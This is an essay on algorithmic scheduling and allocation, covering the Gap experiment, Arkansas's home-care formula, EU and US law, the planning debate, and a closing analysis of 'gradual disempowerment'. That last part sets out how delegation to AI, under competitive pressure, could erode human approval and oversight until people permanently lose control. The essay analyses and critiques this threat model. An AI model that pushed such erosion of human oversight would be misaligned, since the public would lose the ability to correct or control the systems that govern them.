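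A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most such tools in Europe assist managers rather than replace them, but that they often make work more intense despite this human oversight. One reason may be that a manager can approve every rota in person without ever questioning the 4 minutes in the lunchtime calculation.

### Steadier hours at Gap

Firms often defend erratic shifts as necessary for matching staff to customer demand. The clothing chain Gap tested whether it needed them in a randomised experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

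All the stores gave two weeks' notice of shifts and stopped putting people on call. In 19 of them, managers also tried to keep each person's hours similar from week to week and to guarantee a core group a minimum number of hours. Staff there could swap shifts through an app without the manager arranging it.

Median sales rose by 7 per cent in those 19 stores compared with the others, and labour productivity by 5 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* describes the 7 per cent as a rise in profits, but the researchers measured sales. It also reports $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, mostly because more visitors bought something and each visit brought in more money. The researchers later compared average results for every store in each group, regardless of how closely managers had followed the plan. In that analysis, sales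 rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent, which together raised productivity by 5.1 per cent.

The experiment covered one retailer and changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the swapping app contributed. Its results still count against the idea that the rota with the lowest wage bill is best for the firm. A program that cuts staff whenever the shop is quiet counts the wages saved but not the sales an experienced assistant would have made. The researchers also found that head office caused much of the disruption by making late changes to promotions and deliveries, which better forecasts of customer numbers would not have prevented.

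### When software serves the people on the rota

Human managers can be unfair too. A ward manager may give her friends the bank holidays, or forget that a quiet nurse asked for Thursdays off. Software can remember every request, and it can search thousands of possible rotas for one that breaks few of them. One way to do this is to have it minimise

wage bill + λ × number of requests refused,

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the amount the employer will pay to grant one more request. Suppose one rota costs 10,000 and refuses 12 requests, while another costs 10,090 and refuses 3. The second costs 90 more and grants nine more requests, so the program chooses it whenever λ is above 10. At λ = 0, the program would refuse all nine to save a penny. The same software can therefore be considerate or callous, depending on a number that the employer chooses and the nurses do not.

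There is some evidence that workers value platforms that let them choose their own hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used Uber's records to estimate how far drivers' earnings exceeded the value they placed on their time. They estimated that this gain was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements. Some of the economists had worked for Uber, and the estimate depends on a model of what drivers' time is worth at each hour. Still, the main finding is plausible, since drivers can stop work when a child falls ill, which most shop assistants can't do. But drivers may have almost no influence over fares or over whether Uber closes their accounts.

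*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on favouritism from an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half from a person. Workers considered the machine's assignments much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and those who received them worked roughly 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently.

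But the person and the machine followed the same rule, so neither could favour anyone. The workers seem to have trusted the machine to be impartial. That trust is useful because people who don't suspect favouritism can get on with their work, but it also means that workers might resist an unfair rule less when a machine applies it. Among the OECD's managers, Americans commonly thought the tools reduced bias in practice, while those in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or a net increase.

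### Hours of care in Arkansas

Even-handed rules matter most when a public body divides up something that people cannot do without. In Arkansas, a programme for disabled people on low incomes pays for carers who help them wash, dress and eat. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours each person needed. The state then introduced a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people by their answers to an assessment into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

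Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the nurse who visited her could not change the algorithm's result. According to Justia's summary of the case that followed, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent.

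A serious argument for the formula was that two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, and those who argue most persuasively may get more. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the state asked whether it could go back to nurses' discretion, and a federal official said no.

In practice, the formula also applied its mistakes consistently. Lecher describes a coding error that miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people with cerebral palsy, mostly giving them too few. In another case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An error in the code harms everyone with the condition, not just the people a careless nurse visits. But once lawyers have found the error, they can prove it for everybody at once, which is much harder with a nurse's private judgement.

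The courts mostly required proper notice. In February 2017 a judge temporarily stopped Arkansas from using the formula to cut the plaintiffs' hours, and the state's supreme court upheld the order. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the ruling of May 2018 barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because it had not told the public what kind of change it was making or how much it mattered. The judge did not rule that the formula was inaccurate or unfair. Legislators approved an emergency rule later that week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

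From 2019 the state used a simpler system that still relied on algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the first system, reports that the new one found 30 per cent of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. Three people appealed immediately and asked to keep their care in the meantime, but still went without it for several months. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle their case, including $120,000 to each of them (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). A right to appeal gives far less protection to people who need help getting out of bed if that help stops before the hearing.

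### Heidegger on people as stock

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger made a more general complaint in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). He described modern technology as a way of seeing the world in which everything appears as "standing-reserve", a stock kept ready for use. A power station on the Rhine makes the river a supplier of water pressure. A forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but he now serves an industry that needs cellulose for paper. Heidegger thought people could become standing-reserve too, and he took the new talk of "human resources" as a sign of it.

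An assistant waiting at home on call fits this description almost literally. Heidegger's idea adds more when nobody has reason to complain about their hours. Gap's staff got steadier shifts, and the researchers wanted to make their lives better, but the report's title gives employers a different reason for the change, which is that it increases productivity and sales. The same reasoning would have justified erratic shifts if those had sold more jeans, and even a worker with a perfect rota could reasonably find that unsettling.

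A manager who seems to gain from delegating the rota can, like the forester, be part of somebody else's plan. Amazon's warehouse managers, for example, had to defend their staffing decisions against software that was moving their workers.

Critics object that standing-reserve describes an attitude, not an effect of any particular system. A manager with a paper rota might see her staff purely as hours to fill, while one who uses software might know the names of all her staff's children. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), complained that Heidegger argued so abstractly that he could not tell electricity from atom bombs. The charge is fair, since Heidegger said in a 1949 lecture that mechanised farming was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that cannot separate those two will not help anyone choose between a paper rota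 and scheduling software.

Heidegger would have rejected the word "attitude", because he did not think people could stop seeing the world this way just by deciding to. But that makes his account even less useful for judging a particular system, since it would apply equally to the best and worst systems.

A narrower version of his point is easier to test. Software can take account only of what it has been set up to record. If it records that a courier missed a shift but not why, it represents couriers only as a more or less reliable supply of labour, however kind their manager is. This is an effect of a particular system, and an employer can largely fix it by recording reasons and making sure that someone with the power to change the result reads them.

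### The law in December 2026

Several laws now deal with software that makes decisions about workers:

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Anyone whom a fully automated decision significantly affects | In force since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Countries had until 2 December to pass national laws, and four did |
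| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems at work | Employees and self-employed workers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Employees and job applicants | In force since January 2026 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Workers subject to automated decisions | Vetoed in October 2025 |

Article 22 can give workers real influence. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud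 or whose ratings were too low, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

The remedy was slow, however. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The fine goes to the Dutch state, not to the drivers. Article 22 also covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a rota that a manager approves will often fall outside it. Clicking "approve" without looking should not count as meaningful involvement. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human checks in several earlier deactivations were little more than symbolic.

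The Platform Work Directive goes further by letting only humans decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a person review other significant decisions, and can contest those that affect their working conditions. If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status can bring a minimum wage and make it easier to refuse a bad job. But *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, notes that the directive's final text lets each country define the conditions for this presumption.

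All but four EU countries missed the deadline to implement the Platform Work Directive, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli list Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having acted in time, and Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) also names Lithuania. Elsewhere, workers generally cannot use the directive against a private company until their own country passes a law implementing it. The directive does not protect an ordinary shop assistant, and DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany had no plans to extend it beyond platform work.

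The AI Act would cover the shop assistant, but it mainly provides notice and safeguards. Employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them and assign a competent person to oversee it. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions, but the Act gives them no general right to have a decision changed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment that delayed these rules until December 2027.

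The Act treats scheduling software as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. One high-risk example from the European Commission is a program that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, gives the best shifts to those at the top, and lowers the priority of anyone who declines a "priority offer". A program that tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk if they can ignore it without consequences. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would also cover decisions that a manager formally makes but bases significantly on the software, though not everyday matters such as the timing of a lunch break within a shift. A program that used only forecasts and stated availability might escape the rule on task allocation, but it could still be high-risk if it significantly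 changed someone's regular hours.

American state laws vary widely. Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and bans uses that discriminate, but gives workers little else. A California bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools.

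Workers benefit much more from knowing their hours two weeks ahead than from knowing that an algorithm writes the rota. Since 2020, Oregon has required large retail, hotel and restaurant firms to give 14 days' notice of shifts. Firms must pay staff extra for many late changes, and staff can refuse shifts that were not on the original schedule. The law doesn't mention AI, but it adds a cost to revisions that firms could otherwise make with scheduling software at no extra charge. Seattle has a similar law. *Improving Health and Economic Security by Reducing Work Schedule Uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) compared workers in Seattle with workers in other cities and found that the law made schedules more predictable and improved sleep and financial security.

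None of these rights lets a worker change the 4 minutes per customer or the value of λ. An appeal can correct one person's shift, but changing those settings usually takes collective pressure. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. German law has long given ordinary employees a stronger right, because an employer needs the works council's agreement to set the start and end of the working day or to introduce technology that monitors staff. This applies only where employees have elected a council, and most small firms have none.

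## What changes when a whole society hands over allocation

A works council can argue with an employer about a rota. Arguing would be much harder if software set the rotas, stocked the shops and divided up the public budget throughout a country. Some reformers have hoped for a similar system for two centuries, because they thought people who organised production well would no longer need rulers.

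In 1819 the French social thinker Henri de Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine that France had lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen. He wrote that the country would become a body without a soul. If it instead lost thirty thousand courtiers, ministers, bishops and rich landowners, people would be sorry, but the state would come to no harm. He concluded that producers should run the country and that politics would become the science of production. Friedrich Engels took up the idea in *Anti-Dühring* (1878), where he predicted that once social classes had disappeared, the administration of things would replace the government of persons, and the state would die out.

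This is the liberation argument on the largest scale. It works well for questions such as how much copper a power line needs, but badly for anything scarce that people need. Hours of home care are a "thing" to administer, but the Arkansas formula that cut Tammy Dobbs's care governed her days more closely than most laws do. Whoever administers scarce goods decides whose needs come first, and people would disagree about that even in a society without classes.

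### Mill's good despot

The best-known attack on perfect administration is older than any computer. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), took on the common saying that a despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if only the despot were good. He doubted that such a ruler could exist, since the despot would have to follow every branch of administration in every district, in a day of twenty-four hours. Software could come much closer to this than a king, which makes the rest of the argument more relevant now than it was in 1861. Mill granted the despot good laws, fair courts and light taxes, and objected anyway:

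1. Under a good despot, people have no say in their common affairs.
2. Hardly anyone thinks hard about practical matters if the thinking can have no effect.
3. People who do nothing for the public stop caring about it.
4. The main purpose of government is to improve the people themselves.

Even flawless administration would therefore be bad government. Mill thought a good despot did more lasting harm than a bad one, because people under a bad despot keep the spirit to rebel.

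The second premise is too strong. Millions of football supporters study team selection in detail although no manager will consult them. Mill supported the third with the example of ancient Athens and with sweeping, contemptuous remarks about "Orientals". Those remarks deserve little weight as evidence, because he had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India without asking Indians.

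Mill's better example was service on juries and in parish offices, which makes a shopkeeper weigh interests other than his own. Later research by John Gastil and colleagues gives this some support. They found that Americans who had rarely voted were somewhat more likely to vote after serving on a criminal jury that reached a verdict. This is a much smaller change than the transformation of character Mill had in mind.

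The fourth premise is a value judgement. A patient who has waited two years for an operation may reasonably reject it, because she might prefer prompt treatment under a good despot to a long wait in a self-governing country.

People could hand over the administration but keep a vote on its aims. Mill considered something similar, a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils but keeps the final word. He thought this would remove a considerable part of the evil, but that the majority would sooner or later oppose the despot. If the despot gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to crush the opposition or fall. The same question arises when a vote conflicts with an AI administration's plan. If the vote always prevails, Mill's first premise is false and the arrangement is not a despotism.

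His worry about character would remain, because he valued doing public work more than voting. A vote on aims also conveys little. A voter can support a party that promises better care, but cannot state on a ballot how many hours of care are worth a mile of resurfaced road. The plan needs thousands of such figures, much as the bread order needed a cost for each wasted loaf, and whoever supplies them settles most of the aims. Officials already supply many of them, and most citizens never sit on a council, so the change would be smaller for ordinary voters than for the councillors and officials whose work the software took over.

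### Whether anyone can compute the plan

All this depends on a central system being able to work out a good plan for a whole economy. For much of the twentieth century, economists argued about whether this was possible, in what is known as the socialist calculation debate.

Ludwig von Mises began the debate over socialist planning in 1920 by arguing that a socialist state could not compare its options. A proposed railway, for example, would save labour and fuel in some places and use up steel, land and machinery in others, and a planner needs prices to compare the savings with the resources used. Prices for steel mills and locomotives come from owners buying and selling them. If the state owns them all, nobody trades them, so no market prices form.

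In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would announce a price for steel, tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at the announced prices, and then raise the price if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up.

Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never know enough. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is faulty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, much of it is hard to put into words, and it goes out of date quickly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, points out that a planner would therefore need to react in time as well as collect the facts. Hayek thought that prices let people coordinate without anyone collecting all these facts. If a tin mine closes,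 tin becomes more expensive, and a canning factory uses less of it without knowing why the price rose.

In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, Lange said that if he were writing his reply again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, but admitted that some economic problems were too large for any computer of his day. Such problems are still large. By one common estimate, the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, and with one standard method of solving economic plans, doubling the number of products multiplies the work by about eleven.

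Lange and Hayek were partly arguing about different things. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where the information for a decision is held from where the computing happens, and observes that the information is nearly always spread through a population, even when the computing is centralised. Faster computers help with the computing, but they can't use what a foreman knows about his machine unless somebody or something records it.

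Large companies plan internally on a huge scale, and some writers on the left cite Walmart as evidence that planning works. Walmart's example is a fair reply to the claim that planning always fails, but a weak reply to Mises, because Walmart buys its lorries and land at prices set by outside markets.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

AI might change the part of the problem that Lange's computer did not address, which is that local knowledge is hard to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes this knowledge transferable. Software reads old paper records, learns a skilled worker's habits from transcripts of their work, and finds patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer with detailed sales data may now know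 it too.

Their model concerns who should own the shops. Imagine a café chain with two local managers and a head office. Whoever owns a café's premises and equipment has the final say over them, and each person puts more effort into the business if they expect a larger share of the proceeds. Two numbers matter:

- λ (lambda) is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when head office directs both cafés together than when it directs hers alone.
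- α (alpha) is the share of that effort's value she could still earn if she broke with head office and ran her own café.

When the parties divide the proceeds, what she could produce with head office but without the other manager has a weight of 1/6, and what she could produce alone has a weight of 1/2. If head office owns everything, her effort earns λ/6 from the first source and nothing from the second. If she owns her café, it earns 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore motivates her more if

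λ > 1 + 3α.

Central ownership also always motivates head office at least as much, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If she could keep a fifth of the value by herself (α = 0.2), coordination must raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent to guarantee that result.

All this applies only if head office can obtain her knowledge of the neighbourhood. If that knowledge stays in her head, head office's ovens are useless without her, coordination adds nothing to her side of the bargain, and in the model it is always better to give her the café. This is Hayek's conclusion, expressed in terms of incentives. If AI copies her knowledge into a database, the condition above applies instead.

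Head office must also be able to process everything it receives. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K at once, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With α still at 0.2, a head office that can deal with ten cafés in a chain of 50 needs λ to be above 6, while one that can deal with all 50 needs it to be above only 1.21. Better software could shift the balance towards the centre even if it added no new information about any neighbourhood.

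Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer to set when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", its co-founder explained. The four largest firms' share of retail sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But these figures are weak evidence about where decisions are made, because a large firm can still leave decisions to its branches, and cheap imports and bulk buying also helped big chains to grow.

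Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In a franchise, the manual spells out much of the local manager's job, while head office has the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers. An independent restaurant with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain, and might not need to belong to one. Goldfarb adds that computers, the internet and chatbots all spread quickly, and that online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers the tools of large firms.

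Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail wherever branches depend heavily on each other. The evidence so far is mixed. Amazon's vendor managers lost decisions to the centre, whereas many of the managers in the OECD survey said their tools gave them more autonomy. The platform example is also less reassuring than it looks, because a seller who chooses her own stock and prices still depends on a company that sets the fees and can close her account. Goldfarb says his own forecast depends on several competing AI models remaining available.

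Both papers are about firms, and Goldfarb has doubts about using such a model to draw conclusions about socialism. Some of the knowledge a planner needs also does not exist until people make a choice, so no database can hold it beforehand. A family may not know whether it would rather have a bigger flat or a shorter journey to work until it has seen the rents.

The café manager also loses bargaining power. Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that a person who controls indispensable knowledge can gain a say in decisions as well as a higher income. Once the firm can copy that knowledge, it has less reason to consult that person.

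### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the whole of society. Most earlier work on AI catastrophe imagined a system that suddenly seizes power. They describe people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in firms, government and culture. Put briefly, the argument runs:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent.
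2. AI can increasingly supply what they needed people for.
3. Competition rewards the institutions that make the switch.
4. Each switch looks reasonable on its own, and a loss of influence in one institution makes it harder to resist in the others.

Therefore, people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system intending it.

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less obvious influence because institutions need them to function. A government that wants taxes needs a population that earns money, and one that wants to use force needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. With an automated army, the plotters would not have faced such a refusal.

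The open forms of influence could weaken too. People who earn nothing have little to spend, so firms would produce less for them and more for each other. Firms that grew rich this way could lobby for laws that suited them. In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could no longer get even what they need to live. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a disempowered humanity might instead live on in material comfort, much like Mill's picture of a well-managed and passive people.

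### Two wholesalers

The argument depends heavily on the third and fourth premises, and a small example helps to test them. Suppose two wholesalers, Swift and Steady, supply village shops and start with equal sales. Both let AI agents plan their deliveries. At Steady, a person has to approve any plan that drops a shop, and she sometimes keeps a shop that barely covers the cost of supplying it. Her approval costs Steady 30,000 a year in wages, delays and lost profit. The villages gain 50,000 a year from the shops she saves.

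Swift has no such rule and charges slightly less, so each year its sales grow by 10 per cent relative to Steady's:

| Years from the start | Steady's share of sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 30 | 5% |

After thirty years, human approval covers a twentieth of the trade, although Steady never changed its policy and nobody in the villages agreed to this. Steady's directors might well give in after ten years to save the jobs of everyone else at the firm. That decision would be sensible, but it would end human approval immediately. The firm would save 30,000 and the villages would lose 50,000.

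The example does not prove that delegation does harm. If the shops were worth only 10,000 to the villages, society would be 20,000 better off without the approval. Competition would remove the approval in either case, because the 30,000 appears in Steady's accounts and the shops' value to the villages does not.

Steady could limit human review to the few decisions with the largest effects, which would cut the cost and keep most of the benefit, as the trial of stock forecasts for spare parts suggested. Some customers might pay extra for human approval, as they do for fair-trade coffee. A law could also require both firms to have a person approve closures, much as Oregon's scheduling law imposes the same notice period on all large retailers. Then neither firm would lose customers to the other, though both might lose some to a supplier the law didn't cover.

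Human approval can also become a formality. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. These teams could win by being more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well. If Steady's approver started accepting every plan the agent proposed, her firm would become more competitive and could still advertise that a person checks each closure.

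*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in public bodies. An institution that treats human deliberation as slow and expensive delegates more, its staff lose the skill to question the results, and eventually nobody can contest them. The paper sets this in about 2049 and offers it as theory. There is too little evidence on fading skills to say how quickly this would happen, or whether the process would reach that final stage.

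### Votes, property and resistance

People who stop working would still have votes and could still own things. Rich democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, who vote in large numbers and would still do so if AI did everyone's job. But retired people also benefit from the support of workers who expect to retire one day and from a state funded by those workers' taxes, and both depend on labour.

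Oil-rich states give a rough idea of what happens when a government can fund itself without taxing its people's work. Several Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens and give them little say, rather like Mill's despot. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Rights secured beforehand may therefore last. However, Norway still taxes and needs its workers, so it doesn't show whether those rights would survive under a government that did neither.

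Property may protect people less than votes do. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital will not by itself save people from disempowerment. A shareholder who cannot follow what an AI-run company does has only formal authority over it, as the last Frankish kings had over their kingdom. The argument is convincing about control but less so about income, because plenty of people today live comfortably on investments they do not understand. Courts and auditors protect these investors, so their safety depends on those institutions continuing to serve people.

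Citizens will have AI as well, and it could make them harder to ignore. A tenant could use it to contest a benefits decision that she would once have accepted. But the agency can also use AI to answer her and everyone else who appeals. Citizens' influence therefore depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps the institutions they deal with. The daily chatbot users in Beacock and colleagues' study felt more capable in many ways, but reported few gains in influence.

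*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the more sociological objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. That would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

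This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody will notice. Resistance also sometimes works. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing riots, even though the government transported hundreds of rioters to Australia. The objection is weaker against the premise about labour. The screenwriters won because studios could not make their programmes without them, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on anyone. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. He predicts a more turbulent and varied outcome, though not necessarily a happy one.

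Expert opinion lends some support to the worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. Even if governments and firms took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralisation of power above 10 per cent, and likewise for inequality and unemployment. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. The experts were also rating the race between companies and states to build and deploy AI for advantage, not price competition between wholesalers.

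The argument's conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for its steps. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such an argument needs its own support. No country has come near permanent disempowerment by delegating to AI. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that how delegation spreads through a population is still an open research question. Ordinary economics gives good support to the premise that competition favours delegation, but the claim that the losses would be permanent remains a conjecture.

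### Securing both free time and control

Several proposals try to release people from labour without taking away their influence. Each deals with only part of the problem:

| Proposal | What it would secure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A livelihood without a job | Who decides what the economy produces, and whether the payments continue |
| Shared ownership, such as a public wealth fund | A share of the profits, and perhaps a vote | Whether the owners can supervise the managers |
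| Decisions reserved for people | A human say in the most serious matters | Who has to earn a living, and whether anyone looks before approving |
| Competing AI suppliers and portable data | The ability to leave a bad supplier | The income of people who have nothing to sell |
| Citizens' assemblies and local budgets | Practice in public decisions | Whether the government acts on the results |

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would give people without property the freedom from earning a living that Marx and Keynes hoped for. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. People who had lost their economic influence would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

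Alaska shows how such a payment can shrink even in a democracy. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Residents owned the fund in a sense, but they had no individual right to the payment. Mill said a despot's subjects held their liberties "on sufferance", and Alaskans hold a dividend that depends on each year's budget in the same way. They could at least vote the governor out, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018.

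A wealth fund could also vote its shares, which would give the public some control over companies as well as a share of their profits. The votes would cover thousands of technical questions, so the fund would probably use an AI system to decide them. It would then need a way to check whether that system was serving the public, such as independent auditors who answer to the legislature. Otherwise, the public's control over companies would depend on an AI system that nobody was checking.

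Reserving decisions for people deals with control directly. A country could require a human judge to pass sentence and an elected body to set the weights in a formula for home care. Kulveit and colleagues favour limiting AI in critical roles and regularly measuring how much influence people still have, but they recognise that such limits conflict with strong incentives to delegate. One law can bind all domestic competitors. In competition between countries, reserving a decision for people is the greatest disadvantage where speed matters most, as in war or finance. It is very little disadvantage in matters such as school places, where a month's delay doesn't help a foreign rival.

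Setting the weights for home care is also the kind of work that Mill thought would educate citizens. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began letting residents' meetings help decide how to spend its investment budget. Other Brazilian cities copied the method, and the economist Sónia Gonçalves found that they spent more on sanitation and health and that their infant mortality fell. Software could do much of the drudgery in such a scheme by costing each option overnight, leaving residents to argue about which streets get sewers. But participation, like a dividend, can depend on a government's goodwill, and Porto Alegre later suspended its scheme.

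Even a society that adopted every proposal in the table could leave people open to other kinds of influence. Freese (2026), in *Post-work is not post-power*, imagines a country with publicly owned robots and a twenty-hour week, where people still wake up on Saturday feeling that they ought to be more productive. In this country, companies still shape what people want to buy and whom they want to resemble. The same is true of people with full-time jobs, who have less time to think about it.

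The proposals work better together than alone. A basic income lets people refuse bad work, and reserved decisions give them some say over the institutions that pay it. All of the proposals need a government that still responds to its citizens. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why governments respond, people have the most power to bargain for these protections while their labour is still in demand. A country that acted early would have given up some efficiency for a safeguard it didn't need if they are wrong.
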